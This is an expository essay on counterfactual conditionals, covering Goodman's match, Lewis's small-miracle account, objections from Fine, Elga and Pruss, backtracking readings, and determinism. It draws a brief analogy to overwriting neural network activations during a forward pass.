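# Unstated changes in counterfactual suppositions and in interventions on neural networks

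## What a counterfactual supposition leaves unsaid

A conditional is a sentence of the form "if A, then C", where A is the antecedent and C is the consequent. A counterfactual conditional, or counterfactual, is about what would have been the case if something had been different. Its antecedent is usually false, as when someone says "If the match had been scratched, it would have lit" about a match that never left its box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes how philosophers have tried to use counterfactuals to explain causation, dispositions, knowledge and rational choice. Philosophers disagree, however, about what counterfactuals mean.

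Much of the disagreement is about what the antecedent leaves unstated. It names one difference from the actual course of events, but anyone who imagines that difference must also decide what else to change. Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, discusses a pair of sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams that shows this. Nearly everyone accepts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, somebody else did", but few people accept "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, somebody else would have" unless they suspect a second gunman. Both antecedents suppose that Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, but a listener keeps the belief that somebody shot Kennedy when considering the first sentence and sets it aside when considering the second.

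### Goodman's match

The modern discussion starts with Goodman's *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (1947). On the simplest logical reading, "if A, then C" is true whenever A is false or C is true. Goodman saw that this reading is useless for counterfactuals. If some butter never left the refrigerator, the reading makes it true both that the butter would have melted if heated to 150°F and that it would not have melted. A true counterfactual therefore needs a closer connection between antecedent and consequent. That connection is rarely one of logic alone, since scratching a match does not by itself entail that it lights.

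*Counterfactual Conditionals* (Dohrn, 2020) retraces Goodman's search for what connects a counterfactual's antecedent to its consequent. Inferring that a match would have lit if scratched requires a law about matches and some further truths: the match was dry and well made, and there was enough oxygen. A speaker who asserts the counterfactual is committed to these truths. The counterfactual then looks like a compressed argument, and the difficulty is to say which truths may serve as its premises.

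Not every truth about the match can serve as a premise. One is that nobody scratched it, which contradicts the antecedent, so anything would follow. Premises must also do more than be consistent with the antecedent. Suppose that Jones was in neither of the Carolinas. If he had been in one of them, he would have been in North Carolina if we keep the truth that he was not in South Carolina, and in South Carolina if we keep the truth that he was not in North Carolina. Each argument is consistent on its own, but we have no reason to believe either conclusion. Goodman therefore considered also requiring that no other set of truths lead just as consistently to the opposite consequent. This rules out both conclusions about Jones, but the requirement fails in the case of the match.

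Let $S$ stand for the match's being scratched, $D$ for its being dry, $W$ for its being well made, $O$ for there being enough oxygen, and $L$ for its lighting. The law about matches is

$$S \wedge D \wedge W \wedge O \rightarrow L.$$

By logic alone this is equivalent to

$$S \wedge \neg L \wedge W \wedge O \rightarrow \neg D.$$

In the actual situation, $D$, $W$ and $O$ are true, and so is $\neg L$, since the match did not light. Someone who supposes $S$ and keeps $D$, $W$ and $O$ concludes that the match would have lit. Someone who supposes $S$ and keeps $\neg L$, $W$ and $O$ concludes that the match would not have been dry. Chateaubriand (2011) points out that the second form of the law supports the second conclusion exactly as well as the first form supports the first. Someone could also keep $D$, $W$ and $\neg L$ and infer that the air had no oxygen in it. Given the law, $S$ is inconsistent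 with the four truths taken together, so at least one of them has to go, and neither the law nor logic settles which. People who hear the sentence give up $\neg L$ without noticing that they have made a choice.

Goodman's diagnosis was that "the match did not light", though logically compatible with the scratching, would not have stayed true if the scratching had happened. He called a truth *cotenable* with an antecedent when it does not have this defect, and he allowed only cotenable truths as premises. With $A > C$ for "if A were the case, C would be the case", the proposal has two parts:

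- $A > C$ is true when $C$ follows, with the help of the laws, from $A$ together with truths that are cotenable with $A$.
- A truth $P$ is cotenable with $A$ when $A > \neg P$ is false.

The second part uses the notion that the first part was meant to explain, so the account is circular. To show that the match would have lit if scratched, we need its dryness as a premise, so we must first show that dryness is cotenable with the scratching. That means showing that "if it had been scratched, it would not have been dry" is false. The argument for that sentence uses the premise that the match did not light, so to reject the argument we must show that this premise is not cotenable with the scratching. The premise fails to be cotenable exactly when the match would have lit if scratched, which is what we set out to show. Goodman conceded, in words that Dohrn quotes, that on his account we can "never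 explain a counterfactual except in terms of others".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* also describes a smaller fault. A test that checks truths one at a time for compatibility with the antecedent can admit two that together contradict it. Take the antecedent "I struck the match". It is compatible with the truth that the room is dark, and also with the truth that if the room is dark, I struck no match. Together, however, these two truths imply that the antecedent is false.

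Because the definition is circular, it doesn't help anyone who doesn't already know which truths would still have held. It could still be correct, since speakers may well keep just those truths. Dohrn suspects that the problem may start with Goodman's decision to treat a counterfactual as an entailment from premises, which later theorists mostly abandoned. Their theories no longer need the word "cotenable", but it seems to me that they still involve a choice between keeping the fact that the match was dry and keeping the fact that it didn't light.

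### Four kinds of unstated co-change

Arregui quotes the opening formulas of the two accounts that displaced Goodman's, and both formulas allow for unnamed changes. Robert Stalnaker's 1968 recipe is to add the antecedent to one's beliefs, make "whatever adjustments are required to maintain consistency", and see whether the consequent is then true. David Lewis opened his 1973 book with the claim that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. He took this to mean that they topple over in any possible state of affairs in which they have no tails and which resembles ours as much as their having no tails "permits it to".

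Philosophers call such a state of affairs a possible world when it is complete, meaning that it settles every question about how things are. Our universe is one. The metaphysics course handout *Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that a world exactly like ours except for the missing tails will not do for Lewis's sentence, because removing the tails requires other changes. Worlds in which kangaroos use crutches differ too much from ours. Lewis ranks worlds by similarity to try to determine how much should change.

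An *unstated co-change* is a difference from the actual situation that comes with a supposition but isn't stated in it. Co-changes come in at least four kinds, which differ in how they relate to the antecedent.

The least controversial unstated changes are **effects** of the supposed change, which most counterfactuals are used to trace. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) points out that if he were typing different words today, different words would be on the page tomorrow. The flame in Goodman's example is also an effect, and so is the light in the room.

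Changes in the causes of the antecedent are harder to determine. In a story that Lewis borrows from P. B. Downing, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he were to ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. The second line of reasoning is *backtracking*, which means evaluating a counterfactual by letting the causes or the past of the antecedent differ as well. Lewis thinks that the backtracking conclusion is true in the conversation that leads up to it, and that people then return to their usual habit of holding the past fixed. But he allows a short transition period in which the past departs from the actual one. Without it, if a match that was lying a foot away from the striking surface had been scratched, it would have had to cross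 that foot instantly.

A third kind of change follows by **definition or composition**. If a restaurant bill had included one more coffee, its total would have been higher. The total is the sum of the items, so the coffee does not cause the higher total in the way that scratching a match causes a flame. Lewis similarly holds that a counterfactual linking an event to itself, or to one of its own parts, can be true without any causal dependence, because cause and effect must be distinct. In practice, one can wet a match so that scratching it produces no flame, but nobody can add a coffee to the bill, leave the other items alone and keep the old total.

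Finally, a supposition can leave unsaid **which of several ways** the antecedent would come true. In Dohrn's view, if Jones had been in Carolina, it is not settled which of the two states he would have been in. Other cases do have an answer. In an example from Thomas McKay and Peter van Inwagen, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Spain wants to stay neutral in the Second World War but prefers the Axis to the Allies. It is then true that if Spain had fought on one side or the other, it would have fought for the Axis. Negative suppositions almost always raise the issue. For example, "if the wall had not been white" leaves open which other colour it would have been.

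These kinds can overlap. The match's movement to the striking surface is a change in the causes of the scratch, and Lewis notes that the match might get there in various ways, so there may be no fact about exactly how it would have moved.

### Determinism and the limits of holding things fixed

Under determinism, even someone who wants to suppose the scratch and keep everything else as it was has to change the past or the laws of nature, and neither change is stated in the sentence about the match. Determinism is roughly the view that the past and the laws together fix the future. Lewis uses a stricter definition, on which a system of laws is deterministic if any two worlds that obey it perfectly are either exactly alike throughout all of time or not exactly alike through any stretch of time. A world where the scratch happens at noon is not exactly like ours, so if it obeys our laws perfectly,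 it differs from ours during every stretch of the morning and of every century before that. A world with both the scratch and the actual past must therefore violate our laws.

The same issue arises in a neural network, a program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of stages called layers. A layer's *activation* is the list of numbers, or vector, that it computes for a given input, and a *forward pass* is one complete run from input to output. Researchers can stop a forward pass midway, overwrite an activation and let the later layers compute from the new value. In doing so, they suppose the activation had been different, and they must decide what else should differ with it.

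### What might settle the matter

Sometimes you can tell from the wording that a counterfactual is backtracking. Lewis observes that backtracking counterfactuals go naturally with a more elaborate construction, such as "there would have to have been no quarrel" instead of "there would have been no quarrel". This is a weak clue, because the plain form can also express a backtracking counterfactual in a suitable conversation.

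Context can help settle what a counterfactual supposition leaves unsaid. W. V. Quine gives the example of what Caesar would have done if he had been in command in the Korean War. It is natural to answer that he would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his ruthlessness, or catapults if it is about his knowledge of weapons. Lewis accepts each answer in its own context, but not both in the same context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists expect the solution to Goodman's problem to come from a better understanding of context, though they find it hard to explain how context has this effect.

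In the linguist Angelika Kratzer's *premise semantics*, context supplies some facts that are fixed, such as laws, and others that are negotiable, meaning that they should be preserved as far as possible. We add to the antecedent and the fixed facts as many of the negotiable ones as consistency allows. There may be several ways to do this, and the counterfactual is true if the consequent follows in all of them. Suppose that the law about matches is fixed and that the four truths $D$, $W$, $O$ and $\neg L$ are all negotiable. There are then four ways to restore consistency, each of which drops one truth, and only dropping $\neg L$ yields a flame. So it is not true that the match would have lit, nor is it true that it would have been damp. The theory gives the ordinary verdict, that the match would have lit, only if context has already excluded "the match did not light" from the facts worth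 preserving, and Goodman would ask why it is excluded.

The flame depends causally on the dryness and not the other way round, which suggests that the causal structure of the situation determines what else changes under a supposition. The structural causal models of later theorists, which specify what depends on what, turn this idea into a procedure. But people use suppositions for different purposes. Suppose that a driver who was late for work crashed at high speed. An investigator who asks whether speed caused the crash imagines her driving more slowly but just as late. A colleague who knows how she drives when she is late may say that if she had been going slowly, she would have to have left home earlier. The antecedent and the causal facts are the same for both, but their purposes differ. What, then, determines the co-changes: the words of the supposition, the context in which it is uttered,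 the causal structure of the situation, or the purpose of the person asking?

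## Nearest worlds and the small miracle

Stalnaker and Lewis evaluate a counterfactual by checking whether its consequent is true in the worlds that make the antecedent true but otherwise differ least from ours. The answer to Goodman's question about which truths to keep then depends on what "differ least" means. Stalnaker mostly left that to context. Lewis answered in 1979 that, in ordinary cases, the nearest world is exactly like ours until shortly before the time of the antecedent, then breaks our laws in one small place, and obeys them afterwards.

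### The two truth conditions

Stalnaker (1968) uses a selection function $f$, which takes an antecedent and a world and returns a single world. In Dohrn's presentation of the theory,

$$A > C \text{ is true at } w \text{ if and only if } C \text{ is true at } f(A, w).$$

The function must select a world $f(A,w)$ where $A$ is true. If $A$ is already true at $w$, then $f(A,w) = w$, because no other world differs less from $w$ than $w$ itself. If $B$ is true at $f(A,w)$ and $A$ is true at $f(B,w)$, then $f(A,w) = f(B,w)$, which keeps the choices for different antecedents consistent. If $A$ is impossible relative to $w$, the function returns an absurd world where everything is true, so every counterfactual with that antecedent is trivially true.

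Lewis (1973) replaces the function with a comparison. On his condition, $A > C$ is true at $w$ if and only if one of the following holds:

- $A$ is true at no world that is possible relative to $w$.
- Some world where $A$ and $C$ are both true is closer to $w$ than any world where $A$ is true and $C$ is false.

This drops two of Stalnaker's assumptions. One is that there is always a nearest world. Suppose that a stick is one metre long, and ask how long it would have been if it had been shorter. If we compare worlds by the stick's length, 99 centimetres is nearer than 98, 99.9 is nearer still, and the series has no end. Lewis's condition still works here because it does not require a nearest world. (Dohrn doubts that people judge such sentences by differences in length at all.)

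The other assumption is that only one world is nearest. If a fair coin was never tossed, the worlds where it is tossed and lands heads seem exactly as close as the worlds where it is tossed and lands tails. Lewis concludes that "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false, though it would have landed one way or the other. Stalnaker accepts the principle $(A > C) \lor (A > \neg C)$, known as conditional excluded middle, and treats the tie as an indeterminacy. Every way of breaking the tie makes one of the two counterfactuals true, so the disjunction is true even though neither half is. The same disagreement arises for any supposition that could come true in several equally close ways. Lewis requires the consequent to hold in all of them, while Stalnaker treats it as unsettled which one is nearest.

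On both accounts, the nearest world differs from ours in more than the antecedent, because every world where the antecedent is true does. Let $A$ be a false antecedent and let $P$ be any truth, such as that the match is dry. Because $A$ is false, "not both $A$ and $P$" and "not both $A$ and not-$P$" are both true. In any world where $A$ is true, one of these is false. So anyone who changes $A$ also has to decide whether $P$ stays true, and likewise for every other truth.

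Facts that a supposition does not mention often stay as they are in the nearest worlds. Lewis observes that if the United States had thrown its nuclear weapons into the sea, there would have been war, but if all the superpowers had done so, there would have been peace. In the nearest worlds where the United States throws its weapons away, the other powers still have theirs, though the first conditional does not mention them.

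### Nixon and the button

Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, quotes an objection that Kit Fine raised in 1975. In Fine's example, President Nixon had a button connected to nuclear missiles and never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where he presses the button and the wire happens to fail resembles ours much more than a world in ruins does. If the nearest world is the one that most resembles ours in the everyday sense, the counterfactual is false.

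Lewis replies that everyday resemblance is the wrong standard. One alternative he considers defines the relevant worlds as those that match ours exactly until a short transition period before the antecedent, differ during that period no more than the antecedent requires, and obey our laws afterwards. He thinks this works for most everyday counterfactuals, but he rejects it as a general account. It does not apply to suppositions without a date, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. It also makes the past independent of the present by definition, which rules out time travel and precognition.

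Lewis wanted the difference between past and future to come from facts about our world. He therefore ranked four considerations, none of which mentions a direction of time:

1. It matters most to avoid big, widespread and diverse violations of our laws.
2. Next, the region of space and time in which particular facts match perfectly should be as large as possible.
3. Next, even small and local violations of law should be avoided.
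4. Approximate similarity of particular facts has little or no importance.

Lewis calls violations of our laws of nature *miracles*. Assuming the laws are deterministic, he compares four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button. He needs the nearest kind to be the one that matches our world until a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain. Nixon then presses the button, no further miracle occurs, and the missiles launch.

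A world without any miracle avoids even that small violation, but under determinism it differs from ours at every time. It is therefore less close to ours, because perfect match ranks above avoiding small violations.

Fine's world adds another small miracle that breaks the wire. This prevents the nuclear holocaust, but the world still doesn't match ours afterwards. The wire has warmed up, Nixon will write different memoirs, and the movement of his finger has very slightly changed the gravitational field in China. Fine's world therefore requires an extra miracle and gains only approximate similarity to ours, which counts for little or nothing.

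To restore a perfect match with the actual world after Nixon presses the button, a miracle would have to remove every trace of the press. It would have to cool the wire, alter Nixon's memories and put displaced particles in China back in place. Such a miracle would be big, widespread and diverse, and in Lewis's ranking that kind counts most heavily against a world.

In the winning world, the following stay as they were:

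- everything before the transition period, including the connection between the button and the missiles;
- anything too far away for an effect of the miracle to have reached it;
- our laws, except where the neurons fire.

The following change:

- the firing of the neurons, in violation of our laws;
- the steps that lead from there to the button, such as Nixon's decision and the movement of his arm;
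- the pressing of the button, which is the only change that the antecedent states;
- whatever follows from these by law, from the holocaust to the warmth of the wire.

Pruss questions Lewis's ranking. A world whose future matches ours exactly but whose past is radically different seems much further from ours than a world where the background radiation is everywhere higher by an immeasurably small fraction, even though the second world doesn't match ours perfectly anywhere. Lewis could give the same answer he gave Fine, since Pruss is also appealing to everyday resemblance. Pruss accepts the ranking for the sake of argument.

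The length of the transition period involves a trade-off, because a later miracle preserves more of the actual past but may have to be larger. If Nixon was across the room at noon, a miracle at noon would have to move him instantly to the button, whereas a slightly earlier one would only have to affect a few neurons. Khoo's *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited* discusses an example of Jonathan Bennett's in which a dam bursts and kills people in their cars on a low road. If there had been no cars on the road just then, nobody would have died. When we suppose this, we imagine that the drivers had decided earlier not to take that road, which requires a smaller miracle, or set of miracles, than the cars vanishing as the water arrives.

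The period can be much longer. In Pruss's example, if Al Gore had been president in November 2001, he would presumably have been president on Inauguration Day in January, so about ten months of the past would be different. Bennett had already complained in 1984 that Lewis's account keeps only part of the past fixed, while our intuition is that all of it is fixed. Pruss replies that a partial explanation is still worth having, because the more distant past stays fixed.

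### The hat, the coin and the egg

Pavel Tichý published a counterexample in 1976 that shows why approximate similarity has to count for so little. A man always wears his hat in bad weather, and in fine weather he decides at random. Today the weather is bad and he is wearing his hat. If the weather had been fine, it seems that he might or might not be wearing it. But a fine-weather world where he wears the hat resembles ours in one more respect than a fine-weather world where he doesn't. If that resemblance counts, he would definitely be wearing the hat. A defender of Lewis can reply that the resemblance is only approximate, since the changed weather already prevents a perfect match around the man. If approximate similarity counts for nothing, the two worlds are equally close to ours.

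A case that philosophers credit to Sidney Morgenbesser suggests that approximate similarity to the actual world should help determine which worlds are nearest. In Khoo's version, Joe presses a button on a machine that tosses a coin at random, and Sue bets on heads. The coin lands tails. Most people accept that if Sue had bet on tails, she would have won. But a world where she bets on tails stops matching the actual world perfectly before the coin lands, so if the coin lands tails there too, that is only an approximate similarity. If approximate similarity doesn't count, the coin lands heads in some of the nearest worlds, and the counterfactual is not true.

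The best reply, which Khoo adapts from Bennett, is to keep a later fact if it would still come about the way it actually did. Joe's press produces the toss whichever way Sue bets, so we keep the result. If Sue had pressed the button instead of Joe, the toss would have had a different cause, and people do not accept that the coin would still have landed tails. The rule also seems to give the right answer about the hat, because the man is wearing it due to the bad weather and could not be wearing it for that reason on a fine day.

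This reply would make Lewis's account circular, because it uses causal facts to decide which worlds are near, and he analyses causation as a chain of counterfactual dependences. Someone who takes causation as given doesn't have this problem.

A more damaging objection concerns the size of miracles. Lewis needs a small miracle to be enough for a world to depart from the actual course of events, but not enough for a world with a different past to rejoin it. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that a small miracle is often enough for rejoining too. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. Lewis would look for a world where a tiny miracle just before 8:00 makes her put the egg back in the refrigerator. Elga looks for a world where she does not crack the egg but everything from 8:05 onwards matches the actual world.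 After 8:05 that world contains bits of cooked egg, Gretta's memories of cracking it and perhaps a neighbour's videotape. It seems that only an enormous miracle could produce all this if she never cracked the egg.

To show that a small miracle is enough, Elga takes the state of the world at 8:05 and imagines reversing the velocity of every particle. Under Newton's laws, the next five minutes would then be the previous five minutes in reverse. The egg would uncook, and vibrations in the pan and waves in the air would converge on it and throw it up into its shell. This requires very precise coordination among the particles. Many microscopic arrangements look the same as the reversed state on a large scale, but only a tiny proportion of them behave this way, and almost all the nearby arrangements lead to an egg that sits in the pan and cools. Moving a few molecules in the pan can therefore disrupt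 the process, because they knock their neighbours off course and the disturbance spreads until the converging waves can no longer form.

If we take the actual state at 8:05, move a few molecules in the pan, and run the laws backwards, we get a past in which Gretta never cracked the egg. To join that past to our actual future, a miracle only has to put the molecules back. It doesn't have to create the memories or the videotape, because they were already there before 8:05 as traces of something that never happened. Elga's world therefore has one small miracle, as Lewis's does, but it matches the actual world perfectly after the miracle rather than before it. Lewis's criteria give no reason to think that his world is nearer.

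In the past of Elga's world, the egg sat in the pan and warmed up spontaneously. In *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* (2011), Dunn replies by adding a criterion for nearness that takes account of the laws of the special sciences (sciences other than fundamental physics). He counts the Second Law of Thermodynamics among these laws. According to this law, entropy, roughly the disorder of a system, tends to increase. Elga's world violates it on a large scale, so Lewis's world is nearer after all.

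This is probably the best reply available to Lewis, but the Second Law distinguishes past from future, so his criteria would no longer be neutral between them. Pruss makes a similar complaint about a proposal by Douglas Kutach, who considers only worlds that start with low entropy. Losing that neutrality matters for Lewis's attempt to explain why the past seems fixed, but much less to someone who only wants to know what to hold fixed.

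Pruss has his own counterexample, which does not depend on thermodynamics. Suppose that Nixon did press the button, but the Soviets had secretly buried a thousand independent devices along the cable, and these cut off the signal. Nixon was so undecided that he would not have pressed the button if one particular neuron had not fired. It seems clear that if none of the devices had activated, there would have been a holocaust. But it would take a large and widespread miracle for all thousand to fail. A small miracle could stop the neuron from firing, so that Nixon doesn't press the button, no device activates and there is no holocaust. This world is nearer by Lewis's ranking, which makes the counterfactual false.

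A defender could say that speakers take the button press for granted and are really supposing that the devices failed when the signal came. That is plausible, but then the ranking no longer explains why the button press stays fixed. Pruss suspects that people rarely notice such problems because of the antecedents they choose. They usually ask about events that a small, local miracle could have brought about from the past, partly because they already believe that causes come before effects. If Pruss is right, Lewis has described how people usually treat such suppositions but has not explained why the past seems fixed.

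### The quarrel under two resolutions

Lewis offers his criteria only for what he calls the *standard resolution* of a counterfactual's vagueness, which holds the past fixed apart from the transition period. In the story of Jim and Jack, the standard and backtracking resolutions differ as follows.

| | Actual world | Standard resolution | Backtracking resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| They quarrelled yesterday | Yes | Yes | No |
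| Jack is angry today | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel | Yes | Not this time | Yes |
| Jim asks for help today | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jack helps him | No | No | Yes |

Under the standard resolution, the unstated change is in Jim, who somehow overcomes his pride. Under the backtracking resolution, Jim's character stays the same and the quarrel never happened. The antecedent is the same under both, and Lewis thinks context determines which resolution applies. When someone argues that there would have been no quarrel, cooperative listeners adopt a resolution under which the speaker could be right.

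Readers don't keep the backtracking reading for long. Lewis asks whether Jim loses anything by being too proud to ask for help, and answers that he does not, since Jack would have refused anyway. Here Lewis is again assuming that yesterday's quarrel took place. The phrase "there would have to have been no quarrel" helps to prompt the backtracking reading, and Lewis admits that he used it to lure his readers into backtracking. After drawing the distinction, he sets the backtracking resolution aside without giving criteria for it.

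Arregui (2005), in *Layering modalities*, treats the longer phrase as more than a signal. She argues that "would" and "have to" each range over their own set of worlds. Let $N_w(A)$ be the worlds nearest to $w$ where $A$ is true, and let $L_v(A)$ be the worlds where $A$ is true and which best fit the laws and regularities of $v$. Then "if $A$, it would have to be that $C$" is true at $w$ when

$$\text{for every } v \in N_w(A) \text{ and every } u \in L_v(A),\ C \text{ is true at } u.$$

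"Would" selects worlds where the quarrel happened and Jim asks for help anyway. One regularity in those worlds is that Jim doesn't ask for help after a quarrel. "Have to" then selects the worlds where he asks without breaking this regularity, and in those worlds there was no quarrel. The conditional is therefore true even though there was a quarrel in the nearest worlds.

Bennett and Dorothy Edgington had objected to similar proposals on the grounds that if something must have been so, then it was so. Arregui answers that regularities can require things that do not happen. For example, we can say of a strict vegetarian who ate no pudding that if she had eaten some, it would have to have been made without gelatin. Her habits require this, but she breaks them in some worlds. The longer phrase "would have to have been" doesn't help when there is no such regularity. When a driver has stopped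 in front of an unfinished bridge, it is false that the bridge would have to have been completed if he had kept going.

Arregui leaves aside the conclusion of the Jim and Jack story, that if Jim asked, Jack would help. This conditional contains no "have to", and it is true only if the quarrel did not happen in the worlds where Jack answers. She thinks listeners understand its antecedent as "if there had been no quarrel and Jim asked".

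Khoo tries to explain both kinds of sentence. In an example that he takes from Frank Jackson, Smith stands at the edge of a twenty-storey roof with only concrete below, and then steps back. His friend says that if Smith had jumped, he would have died. Beth objects that Smith was rational, wanted to live and could see what was below him. So if he had jumped, there would already have been a net, and he would have lived. Khoo draws three observations from such cases:

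- A conditional about what would have happened later can have a backtracking or a non-backtracking interpretation.
- The non-backtracking interpretation is the default. The friend's relief remains reasonable, however clever Beth's argument is.
- After someone asserts a conditional about what would have happened earlier, such as the one about the net, listeners often give a backtracking interpretation to a following conditional with the same antecedent.

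Khoo doubts that a similarity theory can easily explain all three. Unlimited backtracking does not help. If the nearest worlds break no deterministic laws, they differ from ours throughout history, and in some of them Smith grew up depressed and jumps because he wants to die.

Khoo replaces overall similarity with a branching point in the past. His evidence includes the past tense in "If you had entered tomorrow, you would have missed it", where the entry would be in the future. He suggests that the past tense moves the point of evaluation back to a time $t$. A conditional uttered in $w$ is then about worlds where the antecedent is true and that match $w$ exactly up to $t$. After $t$, these worlds must preserve the relations of causal sufficiency in $w$, meaning which facts are enough to cause which others. They must also preserve any salient later fact that comes about in the same way as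 in $w$, which is the rule that kept the coin landing tails in Sue's case.

If the branch comes just before the jump, it is already settled that there is no net, and Smith dies. If it comes much earlier, four facts could still change: he is rational, he wants to live, he knows what is below him, and there is no net. We cannot keep all four if he jumps. Beth has just mentioned the first three, so we keep those and suppose that there is a net. If she had begun by saying that there was nothing below him, her conclusion about the net would have sounded wrong.

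Listeners prefer late branches by default because they assume that speakers try to tell the truth. A later branch generally leaves fewer worlds, so the consequent is more likely to be true in all of them. But a conditional about an earlier time needs an early branch, since otherwise history would already have settled its consequent. Listeners then keep that branch for the next conditional because they expect the new one to be relevant to the last.

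Khoo gives no general account of which facts are salient, though whether Smith lives depends on them. His explanation of why listeners don't backtrack by default also goes wrong for "might". "If Smith had jumped, he might have lived" is true if he lives in just one suitable world, so on Khoo's account listeners should prefer an early branch and backtrack by default. Khoo accepts this for one reading of "might" and concedes that his evidence for it is inconclusive.

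Khoo also has an example that seems to count against Arregui. A bet pays out if the horse finishes in the top three. John hesitated between Slowmo and Dasher and chose Slowmo at the last second. Slowmo lost badly, while Dasher, Dancer and Prancer took the top places. Khoo judges it true that if John had won, he would have bet on Dasher, but false that he would have to have bet on Dasher. Arregui holds that plain backtracking conditionals are straightforwardly true only when the meaning of the words guarantees their truth, as in "if he were a bachelor, he wouldn't have married". The meaning of "won" does not guarantee a bet on Dasher. Lewis's criteria seem to give the right result, because a last-second change of mind takes a much smaller miracle than a win for Slowmo, and the bet then falls within the transition period.

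## Determinism, choice and what an agent may hold fixed

If the past and the laws together determine what you do, supposing that you did something else means giving up the laws, the past, or an ordinary rule for reasoning with counterfactuals. Lewis lets a law fail so that the past can stay as it was, but other philosophers think this is the wrong choice. Which of these to give up matters in practice because a leading theory of rational choice tells people to ask what would happen if they took each option.

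### The argument

In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) presents the problem as a valid argument from plausible premises. Suppose that determinism is true and that you did not blink at noon.

1. *Past*: if you had blinked at noon, the distant past would still have been exactly as it was.
2. *Laws*: if you had blinked at noon, the true laws of nature would still have been true.
3. *Closure*: if several things would have been true had you blinked, then whatever they jointly entail would have been true as well.

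Under determinism, the distant past and the laws together entail every truth, including that you did not blink. So if you had blinked, you would not have blinked. The same reasoning applies to any other truth and any other act, so nothing would have been different whatever anyone had done.

Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion. Dorr points out that we can easily say which dominoes would have fallen if someone had arranged them differently, and that whether the dominoes obey deterministic laws makes no difference to our reasoning. One of the premises must therefore be false. Dorr thinks it isn't Closure, because the known problems for Closure involve either impossible suppositions, such as someone's being a poached egg, or infinitely many premises. Blinking is possible, and the argument needs only two premises about what would still have been true.

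If Closure holds, either a law would have failed or the past would have differed. Ordinary conditionals don't help us choose between these. It sounds right to say that if you had blinked, history would have had to be different all the way back, but Dorr notes that it sounds just as right to say that a miracle would have had to happen.

### Breaking a law

Lewis rejects Laws because, on his account, the nearest worlds where you blink contain a small miracle. He must concede that if anyone had done even a trivial thing differently, a law of nature would have failed.

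Dorr illustrates how strange this is with a story about Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is true. At a public debate, nobody gives Frank a glass of water. On Lewis's view, if someone had given him one, the law would have had an exception and Frank's life's work would have been a mistake. The view would also let Frank console himself for anything foolish he has done by thinking that if he hadn't done it, he would have been wrong about physics all along.

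A defender of Lewis might say that these sentences sound false only because talk of Frank's career makes listeners hold the laws fixed, which they don't usually do. Dorr replies that the sentences sound at least as false when the speakers have no idea what Frank's career has been about.

### Changing the past a little

Dorr rejects Past instead. On his view, if you had blinked, the laws would still have been true and the past would have been different at every earlier time, but only microscopically, so history would have had the same kings and wars.

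Lewis had doubted that there are such worlds. He thought that two deterministic worlds like ours could not stay slightly different for long, because small differences grow into large ones. Dorr answers with a fact about our best deterministic theories, which is that later states depend continuously on earlier ones. Let $p$ be the initial state of our world, let $F(x,p)$ be the state that it reaches after a time $x$, and let $d$ measure how much two states differ. Then for any length of time $t$ and any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, every initial state $p'$ that is close enough to $p$ satisfies

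$$d\big(F(x,p'),\,F(x,p)\big) < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } t.$$

A world that obeys our laws can therefore stay as close to ours as we like until just before noon, as long as it starts close enough. Lewis worried about the growth of small differences, but here it helps, because it lets a difference that nobody could have noticed at 11:59 lead to a blink at noon. Continuity alone doesn't guarantee that any of these worlds contains the blink. Dorr thinks it very likely that some do, because scientists can successfully model neurons as firing by chance, which suggests that their firing depends very sensitively on microscopic conditions.

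The main drawback of this view is that it makes the distant past depend counterfactually on what you do. If counterfactual dependence were enough for causation, your blinks would have effects in the early universe. Dorr denies that it is enough, and he adds that Lewis is in no position to object, because Lewis's transition period already makes the recent past depend on the present. It is hard to see why a few seconds of such dependence should be harmless if a longer period is not.

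Some suppositions also need more than a microscopic change. If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday, it would have had to be on a course very different from its actual one for weeks or even years, because even the nearest big comets are so far away. Astronomers would probably have seen it coming. Dorr says that we could still hold fixed the rough history of the Earth, including what the astronomers saw. But the air would then have had to bend the comet's light away from their telescopes whenever they looked.

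Barry Loewer also keeps the laws but, Dorr reports, holds much less of the past fixed. Like David Albert, Loewer keeps only the world's *macrostate* (its large-scale condition) at the time of the antecedent, together with the hypothesis that the universe began in roughly the macrostate that it did. This avoids building a difference between past and future into the meaning of counterfactuals, as Lewis also wanted to do. But suppose that Atlantis existed and left no large-scale traces. Loewer's view then has the odd result that we should be confident that if I had raised my arm, Atlantis would never have existed, because nothing he holds fixed makes its existence likely. Dorr avoids this result by holding fixed the approximate course of history up to shortly before the antecedent.

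### Keeping both

In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow rejects Closure so that he can keep both Past and Laws. He limits his theory to what he calls causal counterfactuals, which hold fixed everything the antecedent doesn't influence. Your choices don't influence the laws or the initial conditions of the universe, so if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions would have been the same and there would have been no miracle.

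Gallow evaluates these conditionals in causal models, which consist of variables and the influences among them. To suppose that you chose differently, we change the value of your choice and hold fixed every variable it does not influence. In a model with variables for your choice and for whether a miracle occurs, there is still no miracle, and in a model with variables for your choice and the initial conditions, the initial conditions stay the same.

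Combining the two results would require a model with all three variables, and Gallow argues that no such model is correct. He requires the variables in a model to be distinct, which means at least that every combination of their values must be possible. Without a rule like this, a model could treat playing poker as a cause of playing cards. Determinism rules out the combination of a different choice, the same initial conditions and no miracle, so a model with all three variables breaks his rule.

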